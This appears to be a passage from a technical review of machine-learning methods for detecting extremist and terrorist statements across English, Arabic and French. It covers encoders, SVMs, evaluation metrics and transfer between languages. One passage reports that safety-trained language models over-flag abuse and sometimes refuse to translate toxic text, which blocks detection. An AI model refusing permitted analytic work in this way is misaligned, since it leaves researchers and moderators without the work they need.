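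Benchmark scores have risen slightly. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports an average of 69.9 on MMTEB, which covers ten types of task in more than 250 languages, against 68.32 for Google's previous text-only encoder. Such averages combine very different tasks, and *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* warns that the ranking of encoders depends heavily on the method of combining scores.

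In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders register small changes in wording that alter the meaning, which is closer to what an extremism classifier needs. They changed each English sentence in one controlled way, for example from "The doctor believes the treatment works" to "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". An encoder passes if it places a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version, so guessing would score 50%. They tested encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters in more than 275 languages, and none resolved every case. Encoders detected negation most easily and did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom or replaced a word with its opposite. Scores were about 15% lower for paragraphs with one changed sentence than for single sentences.

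These distinctions separate a threat from a condemnation, and quotes are often several sentences long. Newer encoders are not necessarily better at making these distinctions, since LaBSE, from 2020, ranked at or near the top on all three of the test's datasets.

### What "language-independent" means

QinetiQ calls its system language-independent, which is true only of the procedure. An analyst can run the same encoder and the same kind of classifier on any language the encoder covers, without grammar rules or word lists, but the quality of the results depends on how much text in that language the encoder was trained on.

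Michail and colleagues measured this dependence by comparing each language's average score with the amount of text it has in CC-100, a collection of web pages used to train several of the encoders. The rank correlation was 0.77 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. Scores were also lower in languages whose words the encoders split into many small pieces. Within Romansh, a small Swiss language, varieties with fewer speakers tended to score lower.

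Arabic has far more text online than Romansh but still lags behind English. Yang and colleagues machine-translated questions and used multilingual USE to search for matching English ones. It averaged 65.7 out of 100 for questions left in English, 63.0 for French and 60.7 for Arabic. Lane and colleagues got higher scores when they translated their French and Arabic quotes into English before classifying them. For French, they attributed the improvement to the encoder having been trained on much more English.

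A model built for one language can outperform a multilingual one. In *The Role of Orthographic Consistency in Multilingual Embedding Models for Text Classification*, Abdullah, Gandomi and colleagues (2025) trained separate models for Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Sorani Kurdish, which all use forms of the Arabic script. These models scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher on text classification than XLM-RoBERTa and multilingual BERT. One likely reason is that Arabic attaches articles and pronouns to words, and multilingual vocabularies tend to split the resulting words badly. Both multilingual models date from before 2020, so the gap to current encoders may be smaller.

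### Shrinking the vectors

With 512 or more numbers per quote and few quotes, a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces this risk. It finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most of what remains, and so on, and keeps only the first few. If two numbers always rise and fall together, PCA can replace them with one and lose nothing. QinetiQ applied PCA to its vectors before classifying them. Because PCA ignores the labels, it may discard a direction with little variation that separates extremist quotes from the rest. Newer encoders such as EmbeddingGemma 2 are trained to put the most useful information in the first numbers of each vector, so a user can instead keep the first 128 of the 768.

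Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to find directions along which the average vectors of the classes are far apart and each class is compact. With three labels there are at most two such directions, so LDA is convenient for drawing a flat map. In QinetiQ's map of the English quotes, the terrorist quotes appear quite distinct from the rest, and the centrist and extremist quotes form two groups with some overlap.

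A map like this makes the classes look better separated than they are, because LDA was fitted using the labels of the points on it. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any three points into any two groups, provided that they don't all lie on one line. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for 513 points, and for 839 points it can still do so for nearly every grouping. If someone labelled each of QinetiQ's English quotes by tossing a coin, they could almost certainly find a boundary that separates heads from tails without an error, but it would be useless for classifying new quotes.

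Lane and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that fitting the map to quotes and then plotting those same quotes can give "an artificially simple view of the data". Fitting it to some quotes and plotting others avoids this. They did so in the Brexit test, and the clusters then overlapped. The problem also affects the part of QinetiQ's system that follows a person over time, because that part uses the same two LDA numbers.

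### Six encoders compared on hate speech

Hate speech detection is the nearest task on which researchers have recently compared several modern encoders under equal conditions. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues, posted April 2026, revised May 2026) uses 14,687 Lithuanian, 163,187 Russian and 360,493 English comments labelled for hateful or toxic content. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a separate classifier for each encoder and language. They used CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the AUC for each combination of encoder and language in the revised version.

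| Encoder | Lithuanian | Russian | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmbeddingGemma (first version) | 0.811 | 0.961 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.818 | 0.950 | 0.819 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.859 | 0.969 | 0.828 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.842 |
| Jina v3 | 0.868 | 0.972 | 0.837 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.855 |

Only Multilingual E5 and Snowflake Arctic were in the top group (encoders that no other encoder beat by a statistically significant margin) in all three languages. EmbeddingGemma has a good record on MMTEB and was close to the best in English, but it came last in Lithuanian, so a high benchmark average is weak evidence of how well an encoder handles a particular smaller language.

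The differences between the datasets were much larger than those between the encoders. The worst encoder in Russian scored almost 0.1 higher than the best one in English, although English has the most training text. Vaičiukynas and colleagues suggest that the English collection is harder because it merges many sources. Each language has its own comments and labelling rules, so the table can't show which language an encoder works best in.

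The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier was about equally accurate on hateful and harmless comments. The best English accuracy was 76.9%, so the classifier missed about 23% of the hateful comments and flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. For Russian, where accuracy was 92.2%, both rates were about 8%.

The change from April to May shows how much the results depend on the data. The revised Lithuanian set included 2,633 additional comments about institutions. Lithuanian accuracy with Jina v3 fell from 81.0% to 78.8%, a bigger change than the gap between the four best encoders, while the Russian and English results hardly changed. The April version included a very small encoder that averages fixed vectors for word pieces, much like the early methods. It trailed the best encoder by only six or seven points in each language.

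Using PCA to shorten the vectors from 1,024 numbers, the length for most of the encoders, to 32 lowered the best accuracy by 0.2 points in English, 1.1 in Russian and 2.2 in Lithuanian, so a detector can work on short vectors with little loss of accuracy. Training on hateful comments alone worked far worse than training on both hateful and harmless ones, with a best accuracy of 63% in Lithuanian, 67% in English and 81% in Russian. A detector therefore needs a good sample of ordinary speech as much as it needs extreme statements, and QinetiQ's sample of ordinary speech came mostly from politicians.

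## Training the classifier and what it achieved in English

In its English experiments on extremism, QinetiQ used support vector machines (SVMs), a standard method since the 1990s, to find the boundary between the labelled vectors.

### The widest gap

The simplest boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and its flat equivalent, a hyperplane, in 512. If one line separates the extremist points from the centrist ones, many slightly different lines will too. An SVM uses the line with the widest empty strip around it. A new extremist quote will rarely land exactly where an old one did, and a wide strip leaves room for small differences.

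The width of the strip is the margin. The points on its edges are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting all the other quotes and retraining the program would not move it.

In symbols, the program gives a quote x the score

f(x) = w · x + b

and the sign of the score decides the label. Training chooses the vector w, which sets the direction of the boundary, and the number b, which sets its position. If the support vectors score exactly +1 and −1, the margin is 2 / |w|, so the widest strip belongs to the shortest w. Real quotes overlap, so training also has to allow some mistakes. It minimises

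½|w|² + C × Σᵢ ξᵢ

Here ξᵢ is 0 if quote i is on the correct side of the strip, and grows the further the quote lies inside the strip or beyond it. C sets the weight given to these violations. A high C makes the boundary follow the training quotes closely, including any that the raters mislabelled, while a low C gives a wider strip and more training errors.

### Curved boundaries

A flat boundary works badly if one group lies between two clusters of another. This could easily happen in QinetiQ's data, where the extremist quotes come from both Islamists and the American far right, and ordinary political speech may lie between the two.

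A kernel gets around the problem. It is a function that measures how similar two vectors are, and the SVM then scores a new quote by its similarity to the support vectors. QinetiQ used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

K(u, v) = exp(−γ × |u − v|²)

The kernel is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ. Of the three invented statements from before, A ("Join the armed struggle") is at (0.6, 0.8), B ("Take up arms with us") is at (0.8, 0.6) and C ("The library opens at nine") is at (0.8, −0.6). The squared distance between A and B is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so with γ = 1 their similarity is e^−0.08 ≈ 0.92. For B and C, the squared distance is 1.44 and the similarity is about 0.24.

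The score of a new quote x is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is +1 for an extreme support vector and −1 for a harmless one, and αᵢ is a weight that training sets. Suppose the only training statements are A, labelled extreme, and C, labelled harmless. By symmetry b is 0 and both weights are 1.16, which gives A a score of +1 and C a score of −1. Statement B, which was not in the training data, scores 1.16 × (0.92 − 0.24) = 0.79, so the program flags it. With γ = 100, the similarity of A and B would drop to 0.0003 and B would score almost 0. The program would recognise A itself and hardly anything else.

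Lane and colleagues tried both linear and RBF kernels on the English quotes. The RBF kernel did slightly better every time.

### Rare classes and the choice of settings

With 681 centrist quotes and only 28 terrorist ones, the sum of violations depends mostly on the centrist quotes, so it stays small even if the boundary puts every quote on the centrist side. One remedy is up-sampling, which copies quotes from the rare classes. In experiments with word counts, Lane and colleagues drew extremist and terrorist quotes at random, with repeats, until each class was as large as the centrist one. On average, each terrorist quote then appeared about 24 times. Up-sampling has to come after the split into training and test data, or copies of one quote end up in both.

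Class weights have much the same effect without the copies, because they raise the penalty C for mistakes on rare classes. Neither method adds any information. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) trained a model to sort descriptions of terrorist attacks by type, and gave each hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing. The model still reached an F1 of 0.37 on hijackings, compared with 0.95 on bombings.

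For the text vectors, Lane and colleagues included the weights in balanced accuracy, the score they used to choose the settings. They ran a grid search, which tries every combination of listed values for the kernel, its parameters and the number of PCA components. For example, five values for each of three settings make 125 combinations.

The classifiers were scored with 10-fold cross-validation. The program splits the 839 quotes into ten parts of about 84, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every quote therefore gets one prediction from a model trained without it.

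The English study reports the best configuration for each experiment. If the same ten tests were used both to choose that configuration and to calculate its published score, the score is somewhat too high, because the best of many combinations scores well partly by luck. In the 2023 study, Lane and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the settings on a separate validation set.

### From a score to an alert

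Platt scaling, the usual way to convert an SVM's scores into probabilities, fits an S-shaped curve that maps each score to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose three extreme statements get probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Extreme statements flagged | Harmless statements flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
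| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

The ROC curve plots the last two columns for every possible threshold. The AUC can also be calculated by counting pairs of one extreme and one harmless statement. In 12 of the 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, the extreme statement has the higher probability, so the AUC is 12/15 = 0.8.

Because the AUC only measures ranking, it ignores how rare the extreme class is. The best model in Meher's comparison had an AUC of 0.84 for attacks in which hostages are held on the spot, but an F1 of only 0.49. These attacks made up 0.6% of the data, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the other 99.4% greatly lowers precision.

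### QinetiQ's results on English quotes

Lane and colleagues started with word counts. The best version, which used single words, labelled 94% of the centrist quotes correctly, but it often mislabelled extremist and terrorist quotes as centrist, despite the up-sampling.

With text vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, the three-way classifier correctly labelled 76% of the centrist, 47% of the extremist and 97% of the terrorist quotes. It labelled 43% of the extremist quotes as terrorist and the remaining 10% or so as centrist.

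The vectors gave a balanced accuracy of 73%, against 33% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the fairer measure here, though plain accuracy was lower than with the word counts. The vectors classified about 606 of the 839 quotes correctly, or 72%, while the word counts classified 640 correctly among the centrist quotes alone.

The classifier was weakest on the terrorist label. If it gave that label to 43% of the 130 extremist quotes, it mislabelled about 56 of them, twice the number of real terrorist quotes. In that case, at most a third of the quotes it labelled terrorist were really terrorist.

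Lane and colleagues then trained two yes/no classifiers. The first separated terrorist quotes from all the others. It caught 97% of the terrorist quotes (about 27 of 28) and classified 95% of the others correctly, with an AUC of 0.97. It could catch all the terrorist quotes at a false positive rate of 10%, which would raise the number of false alarms among the 811 other quotes from about 41 to about 81.

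For the second classifier, the team removed the terrorist quotes and used it to distinguish extremist quotes from centrist ones. It identified 81% of the extremist quotes, with an AUC of 0.91. It could not identify all of them without a high proportion of false positives.

Terrorist quotes may be easier to find than extremist quotes because they are about specific subjects. Their most typical words referred to the "twin towers" and other buildings and infrastructure that terrorists have attacked. Extremist quotes cover a wider range of subjects, some of which also come up in ordinary politics.

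QinetiQ's English experiments on Brexit also suggest that subjects are easier to detect than attitudes. In 2023, Lane and colleagues used a similar SVM with the multilingual encoder to tell whether a Wikiquote quote was about Brexit. It reached a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the classifier had to decide whether a quote was against Brexit, neutral or in favour, balanced accuracy fell to 57%, and on speeches in the House of Commons it was 65%, compared with 33% for guessing. The choice of encoder mattered much less, as multilingual USE beat the English version by 2 to 4 points on the same English quotes.

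### Why two questions worked better than one

Lane and colleagues concluded that an accurate system should run the two classifiers in sequence, first for terrorism and then for extremism. They found the same advantage for yes/no classifiers in Arabic. An SVM draws one boundary between two groups, so a three-way version has to combine several boundaries. In a yes/no task, the grid search can choose the number of PCA components and the kernel settings for that one question.

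Some of the improvement comes from the task being easier, though. The extremism classifier could not mistake an extremist quote for a terrorist one, because it had no terrorist label. The three-way classifier had labeled only about 10% of the extremist quotes as centrist, so it had already distinguished about 90% of them from centrist quotes, but it also wrongly flagged 24% of the centrist quotes. The extremism classifier's 81% is no better on this measure unless it came with far fewer false alarms.

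Lane and colleagues also describe the confusion between extremist and terrorist quotes as "solved", but their figures don't show this. Of the 811 quotes that were not terrorist, 681 were centrist, so a classifier could get 95% of the whole group right and still do poorly on the extremist ones. If all of the 41 or so false alarms were extremist quotes, 31% of the extremist quotes would still be labelled terrorist, down from 43%.

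Running the two classifiers in sequence still looks like the right choice. In the worst case, all 41 of the first classifier's false alarms would be extremist quotes that the second would have labelled correctly. The pair would then get about 64 of the 130 right, compared with 61 for the three-way classifier. In the best case, the pair would get about 105 right. The published scores are for each classifier separately, so the pair's position in this range is unknown.

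### Jihadist tweets in 2018

SVMs had already worked on a much larger collection of extremist text. De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018), in *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech*, identified 367 Twitter profiles that supported jihadist groups, using clues such as usernames, profile pictures and vocabulary. They collected 49,311 tweets from these profiles between October 2014 and December 2016, mostly after attacks such as those in Paris and Brussels. For comparison, they gathered 15,000 random tweets and 35,166 tweets by 66 reporters, imams and others who wrote about Islam, Syria or Western culture without hatred.

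The classifier's features were character trigrams, which are sequences of three characters. The word "kuffar" (unbelievers) becomes kuf, uff, ffa and far, and the variant "kufr" becomes kuf and ufr. The two spellings share kuf, so the classifier can connect them, whereas a classifier using word counts would treat them as unrelated. This suits tweets full of slang and improvised transliteration, although trigrams, like word counts, don't represent meaning.

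De Smedt and colleagues trained the SVM on 45,000 hateful and 45,000 safe tweets and tested it by 3-fold cross-validation. Recall, precision and F1 were all about 82%. On English tweets alone, F1 was 79%. The researchers warned that half of their test tweets were hateful, while in real life there are probably thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one.

The classifier was also tested on other sources, which is harder. Its accuracy was 80% on 5,000 messages from jihadist Telegram channels and 86% on a mixture of 50 jihadist manifestos and 450 Wikipedia articles. But because most of the mixture was Wikipedia articles, only 40% of the texts it flagged were jihadist (40 manifestos and 60 Wikipedia articles).

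The team initially labelled tweets by author rather than by content. They double-checked both collections, but their printed sample includes a tweet in which the writer merely tells another user "no problem". Under QinetiQ's definitions, such a tweet would be centrist, whoever wrote it.

### Fine-tuned models

In the systems described so far, training adjusts only the boundary and leaves the vectors unchanged. Fine-tuning also adjusts the language model that produces the vectors. This can capture distinctions that a general encoder misses, but with few examples, a model with millions of adjustable numbers may learn little more than which label is most common.

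In QinetiQ's own attempt in 2023, Lane and colleagues fine-tuned models from the BERT family and compared them with multilingual USE plus an SVM on the same split of the data. On attitudes to Brexit in House of Commons speeches, the fine-tuned model's balanced accuracy was 2 points lower, and the gaps in French and Arabic were mostly larger. The fine-tuned models were often heavily biased towards the class with the most training data. Lane and colleagues thought that better settings and up-sampling would help, so this was a weak test of fine-tuning.

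With more labelled data, fine-tuning is a reasonable choice. In December 2024, Riabi and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T, a version of XLM-RoBERTa with extra training on 200 million tweets, on COUNTER's call-for-action scale. The model reached a macro-F1 of 64.6 out of 100 on the English posts. This score isn't directly comparable with QinetiQ's, because the scale has five steps and the raters often disagreed about the English posts.

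Training such a model on extremist forum posts before fine-tuning improves it. In June 2025, de Kock and colleagues trained XLM-T to predict hidden words in about 9 million posts from each of the forums Incels and Stormfront, which requires no labels. They then fine-tuned it on COUNTER. The additional training raised macro-F1 by up to 5.2 points. It helped even when the forum's ideology was unrelated to the test posts, perhaps because extremist forums share a style.

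### Prompted models against trained ones

In most comparisons up to 2026, models trained on the task have performed better than zero-shot prompting. Prompting would be very useful if it worked as well, because labelled examples are so scarce.

The study closest to QinetiQ's task is *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, February 2025). It used 4,933 Indian posts in three classes: derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous (likely to lead to violence). Mahajan and Rangaswamy tested several sizes of Llama, Meta's open model family, and two OpenAI models. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 on 987 test posts.

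| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 34.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 42.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.2 | not tested |

The smallest Llama model, after fine-tuning, scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Even an SVM from the earlier study that published the posts scored 57.2, though probably on a different selection of test posts. Model size made little difference after fine-tuning. Asking a model to justify its answer before giving a label improved zero-shot results but worsened the results of fine-tuned models.

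All the posts in this collection were extreme in some way. The test therefore measured how well models sort kinds of extreme speech, but not whether they can pick extreme posts out of ordinary ones, which a monitoring system has to do first.

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, September 2025) covers related tasks in ten datasets and five languages. Fine-tuning usually worked better than prompting. On English tweets with harmful claims about COVID-19, RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 354 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.92 after fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 0.76 when prompted with an expert's definition. On political bias in news, the same Llama model averaged 0.42 with prompting and 0.79 with fine-tuning.

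A detailed prompt sometimes worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. To detect highly partisan articles, Maggini and colleagues wrote a codebook of detailed rules, with examples of clear and borderline cases. With it, Llama scored 0.81 without fine-tuning, against 0.82 for the fine-tuned version. Adding labelled examples to the prompt was less reliable. On the same articles, Llama's F1 fell from 0.75 with one example to 0.59 with ten.

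The result also depends on the kind of label. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned model at classifying positive and negative sentiment, but fine-tuned models outperformed most prompted models on genre and topic. Genre and topic classification rely on fixed label sets with specific guidelines. QinetiQ's labels are similar, because there is no reason to expect a general language model to separate "extremist" from "terrorist" statements where three raters in one team did.

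Newer prompted models have come closer to fine-tuned ones but still trail them in accuracy. In March 2026, Meher compared models on 2,000 descriptions of terrorist attacks, not on extremist statements. Three fine-tuned models labelled 73% to 80% of the descriptions entirely correctly, while Gemini 3 Flash got 66%, Claude Haiku 4.5 61% and DeepSeek V3.2 56% without fine-tuning. Meher's conclusion that no prompted model matched any fine-tuned one holds for accuracy but not for macro-F1, which gives rare attack types the same weight as common ones. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 of 0.60, slightly ahead of the 0.58 of Meher's own fine-tuned model, which had learned from 170,623 examples. Macro-F1 is the more relevant measure for extremism detection, which is about finding rare classes.

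In August 2026, Nikolaev and Mattheis ran the most recent of these tests on extremist text itself. They prompted four open models to find extremist documents in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, a collection of text for training language models. Extremism was rare in the sample, as it would be in real monitoring. Under the UK definition, Llama 3.3 flagged 587 documents, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, confirmed 38% of them. GPT-4o mini confirmed 62% of the 315 documents flagged by the newer Qwen 3.5 and 77% of the 195 flagged by Gemma 4.

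Agreement between Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini was weak evidence that a document was extremist. Mattheis, a specialist in extremism, read 30 documents that both models had accepted, ten for each definition, and judged only 10 of them extremist. Another 6 were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The 10 extremist documents included 5 for the UK definition, 3 for Schmid's and 2 for Berger's, but ten documents per definition are too few to rank the definitions. Nikolaev and Mattheis could not measure recall, because that would have required reading the documents that the models rejected.

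Prompted models also have a threshold that the user did not choose. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some models consistently flagged too little abuse, while others, which had gone through safety training that rewards caution, flagged too much. A user can ask a prompted model for probabilities and set a threshold on them, as with an SVM, but calibrating it requires labelled examples.

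The two approaches can work together. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which small, fast models check every post and large ones handle only the doubtful cases, such as sarcasm or coded language, because running a large model on everything is slow and expensive. An SVM suits the first role well. De Smedt and colleagues trained theirs in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware, and it processed hundreds of texts in less than a second.

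## Results in Arabic and French and transfer between languages

In 2023 QinetiQ applied its English method to Arabic and French. Lane and colleagues again trained an SVM on sentence vectors, now from the multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, and tested it by 10-fold cross-validation. The table gives the balanced accuracy for each task and the score expected from guessing. A dash means the team reported no result.

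| Task | Quotes in each class | Guessing | Original language | Translated into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic: terrorist or not | 21 and 2,293 | 50% | 93% | – |
| Arabic: extremist or centrist | 117 and 2,176 | 50% | 95% | – |
| Arabic: all three labels | 21, 117 and 2,176 | 33% | 76% | 78% |
| French: about Brexit or not | 135 and 1,132 | 50% | 85% | – |
| French: against, neutral or soft Brexit | 75, 45 and 15 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
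| French: the same three plus "other" | 75, 45, 15 and 1,132 | 25% | 52% | – |

The two yes/no scores in Arabic are high, but very different classifiers could have produced them. A classifier that found 18 of the 21 terrorist quotes and raised no false alarms would score 93%, and so would one that found all 21 but wrongly flagged about 320 of the other quotes (14%). Lane and colleagues printed no confusion matrix for Arabic, so readers can't tell which is closer to the actual result.

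In French, the classifier was fairly good at identifying when deputies were talking about Brexit but poor at identifying their attitude to it. It did slightly better with four labels than with three, even though four are harder to guess, probably because the fourth label, "other", was easy to identify. If it got 85% of the "other" quotes right, it would have averaged only 41% on the three attitudes.

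### Setting Arabic beside English

In the conclusion of the 2023 paper, Lane and colleagues compare 81% for extremism and 97% for terrorism in English with 95% and 93% in Arabic. But the English figures are recall, while the Arabic ones are balanced accuracy, which also depends on how many harmless quotes are classified correctly. A program that flagged every quote would have a recall of 100% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

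The English study gives enough figures for a fairer comparison. Its terrorism classifier correctly labeled 97% of the terrorist quotes and 95% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 96%. For extremism, the text gives only the recall, 81%, so balanced accuracy could be at most 90.5%, even if the classifier made no mistakes on centrist quotes. Balanced accuracy for the three labels was 73%.

| Balanced accuracy | English | Arabic |
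| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist or not | 96% | 93% |
| Extremist or centrist | 90.5% at most | 95% |
| All three labels | 73% | 76% |

On this basis, Arabic scored lower than English on terrorism and higher on extremism. The encoder is unlikely to represent Arabic better than English. The Arabic quotes may be easier to separate because nearly all the centrist ones come from one parliament. The encoders also differed, and the multilingual one scored 2 to 4 points higher than the English one on the same English quotes, which is about the size of the three-way gap.

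Lane and colleagues suggest that the multilingual encoder did better in English because text in other languages gave it more abstract knowledge about the world. That is possible, but Google also trained the two encoders on different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra languages.

### Why translation helped

Translating the quotes into English before training and testing raised the three-way score by 6 points for French and 2 for Arabic. Lane and colleagues attribute the French gain to the encoder's heavier training in English and say that the Arabic result follows the same pattern.

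The gains correspond to very few quotes. Each of the 15 soft-Brexit quotes accounts for 2.2 points of the French score, so classifying three more of them correctly would be enough for the whole improvement. In Arabic, each terrorist quote accounts for 1.6 points. The team published no margins of error, and a different split of the data could plausibly have changed the scores by as much as the reported gains.

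Another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the raters labelled the Arabic quotes, and apparently the French ones too, from machine translations. A classifier given the same translations gets the wording that the raters judged, including any mistranslations. Part of the gain might therefore disappear if native speakers labelled the originals.

### Models from the BERT family

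Lane and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT for English, CamemBERT (a model built for French) and XLM-RoBERTa for Arabic. They first tried the Arabic model AraBERT but found the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa easier to use. Because fine-tuning took a lot of computation, they replaced cross-validation with a single training-test split and scored multilingual USE on the same split.

The fine-tuned models trailed multilingual USE by only 2 points on House of Commons speeches, but by 13 on French attitudes and 14 on the three Arabic labels. However, CamemBERT was 5 points ahead of USE at deciding whether a French quote was about Brexit, a task with 1,267 labelled quotes, compared with 135 for French attitudes. Fine-tuning a model built for the language may be worthwhile once there are enough examples, which fits the pattern in larger studies.

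Multilingual USE scored 4 to 10 points lower on the single split than in cross-validation, which Lane and colleagues put down to the smaller training sets. More labelled quotes might therefore improve the Arabic and French scores more than translation did.

### Labelling in one language and classifying in another

The most valuable use of a multilingual encoder would be to avoid labelling each language separately. Lane and colleagues write that alignment techniques make it possible to label text in one language and analyse text in another, without experts in each target language, but they report no test of this. Every classifier in the table was trained and tested on quotes in the same language, and the translation experiments used translated quotes for both training and testing.

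QinetiQ could have tested transfer between English and Arabic, since its quotes in both languages carry the same three labels. It would have had to put all of a speaker's quotes in either the training or the test data. Osama bin Laden is quoted in both languages, and his English quotes are presumably translations from Arabic, so the same statement could otherwise appear in both training and testing.

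The closest evidence comes from research on hate speech. Arango Monnar, Perez Rojas and Polete Labra (2024), in *Cross-lingual hate speech detection using domain-specific word embeddings*, trained classifiers on tweets in English, Spanish or Italian and tested them on each of the three languages. The text representations they compared included LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder, so that part of the experiment resembles QinetiQ's design.

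With LASER, the F1 score on English tweets was 67 after training on English and 54 after training on either Spanish or Italian. Training on another language also lowered the score on Spanish tweets, from 64 to between 52 and 55, and on Italian tweets, from 77 to 55. Conditions for transfer were fairly favourable, since Italian and Spanish are closely related and all three collections cover similar targets, mainly immigrants and women. The best result for any pair of languages was 65, for a classifier trained on Italian and tested on Spanish tweets with XLM, another multilingual model.

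Arango Monnar and colleagues argue that general-purpose word vectors miss the way hateful writers use ordinary words. They trained new vectors on tweets containing terms from lists of hateful words, then aligned the vectors across languages with a bilingual dictionary. In general-purpose vectors, the nearest English word to the Italian "migranti" is "migrants", but in theirs it is "illegals". Their vectors had only 100 numbers per word, yet gave the best score in three of the six transfers. A similar approach might help with extremist text, which is also full of ordinary words with special meanings.

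### Translation as a route to English labels

A team can also reuse English labels by translating each new text into English and running an English classifier on it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta, compared this approach with classifying the original text in 17 languages. It tested toxicity detection, with toxicity defined broadly enough to include hate speech.

Whether translation did better depended on the data used to train the classifiers it was compared with. It did better than classifiers trained on a different kind of text, such as video comments when the test used social media posts, in 13 of 16 languages. Where a classifier trained on matching data existed, translation did better in only 3 of 7. These results compare the best available combination on each side, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages with one fixed classifier.

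Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text online and good translation systems, so it is least useful where labelled data are hardest to find. The web collection that the researchers used to measure how much text each language has online contains about 333 million documents in French and 58 million in Arabic, so both are far from the worst cases. The QinetiQ gains are consistent with this ordering but too small to confirm it.

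Safety training can make a language model refuse to translate toxic text. If it refuses to translate a call for murder, the classifier never receives the statement it is meant to detect. In *Translate, then Detect*, further training on translation reduced refusals but sometimes made toxicity detection worse in languages with little online text.

### COUNTER: one model for three languages

COUNTER has radical content in all three of QinetiQ's languages, and Riabi and colleagues used it to test whether training on all three languages together beats training on each alone. They fine-tuned XLM-T on the five-step call-for-action scale in three ways:

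| Training data and design | English | French | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One language only | 64.6 | 65.7 | 59.4 |
| All three languages, one shared output layer | 64.0 | 60.9 | 56.9 |
| All three languages, a separate output layer for each | 66.7 | 68.8 | 59.5 |

The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, averaged over five runs. The output layer, the last part of the model, turns its internal representation of a post into one of the five grades. When all languages shared this layer, the extra data lowered the scores for every language. When each language had its own output layer, English improved by 2 points and French by 3, while Arabic did not change.

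The gains from separate layers are no bigger than the variation between runs, which was 3 to 4 points, but the 8-point gap in French between the two multilingual designs is harder to explain that way. It suggests that the same representation should be scored differently in different languages. The linguists who relabelled the English posts also found them cruder, so a post that stands out in French might look average in English, yet a shared layer has to apply one standard to both.

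This matters for QinetiQ's proposal because a classifier trained on English and applied to Arabic is an extreme case of a shared output layer. It learns its decision boundary from English and has no Arabic examples to correct it. COUNTER's models were trained on labelled posts in every language, and Riabi and colleagues did not test a model on a language without training it on labels in that language.

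Arabic also had the weakest rank correlation between predicted and true grades, a more forgiving measure, at 0.58 compared with 0.75 for English and 0.71 for French. Training the model to predict a number on the scale raised the Arabic correlation to 0.63 and limited the model's errors to neighbouring grades, but macro-F1 fell to 49.5. That could be worthwhile for ranking posts by urgency.

### Transfer among 14 languages

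Bokaei, Magdy and Webber ran the largest of these transfer experiments in *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026). They took a public hate speech dataset for each of 14 languages and reduced the labels to hate or not hate. Where possible, they sampled about 9,000 training posts per language, split equally between the two labels. Persian, Malay, Korean, Chinese and Hindi had fewer. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 separately on each language and tested each of the 14 models on all 14 languages, which gave 196 scores.

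Training and testing in the same language usually worked best, with a macro-F1 of 96 for English, 94 for French and 91 for Arabic. Some models transferred fairly well to other languages, such as the English-trained model, which scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. Others failed, such as the Chinese-trained model, which scored 38 on Arabic. Half of the Arabic test set is hateful, so random guessing would score about 50 and giving every post the same label would score 33. The score of 38 therefore suggests that the model gave nearly every post the same label.

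Bokaei and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of Gemma, Google's open model family. The table shows the Gemma 4 results for QinetiQ's three languages. The last row shows how the instruction-following version of the same model scored when the researchers prompted it without training it on labelled posts.

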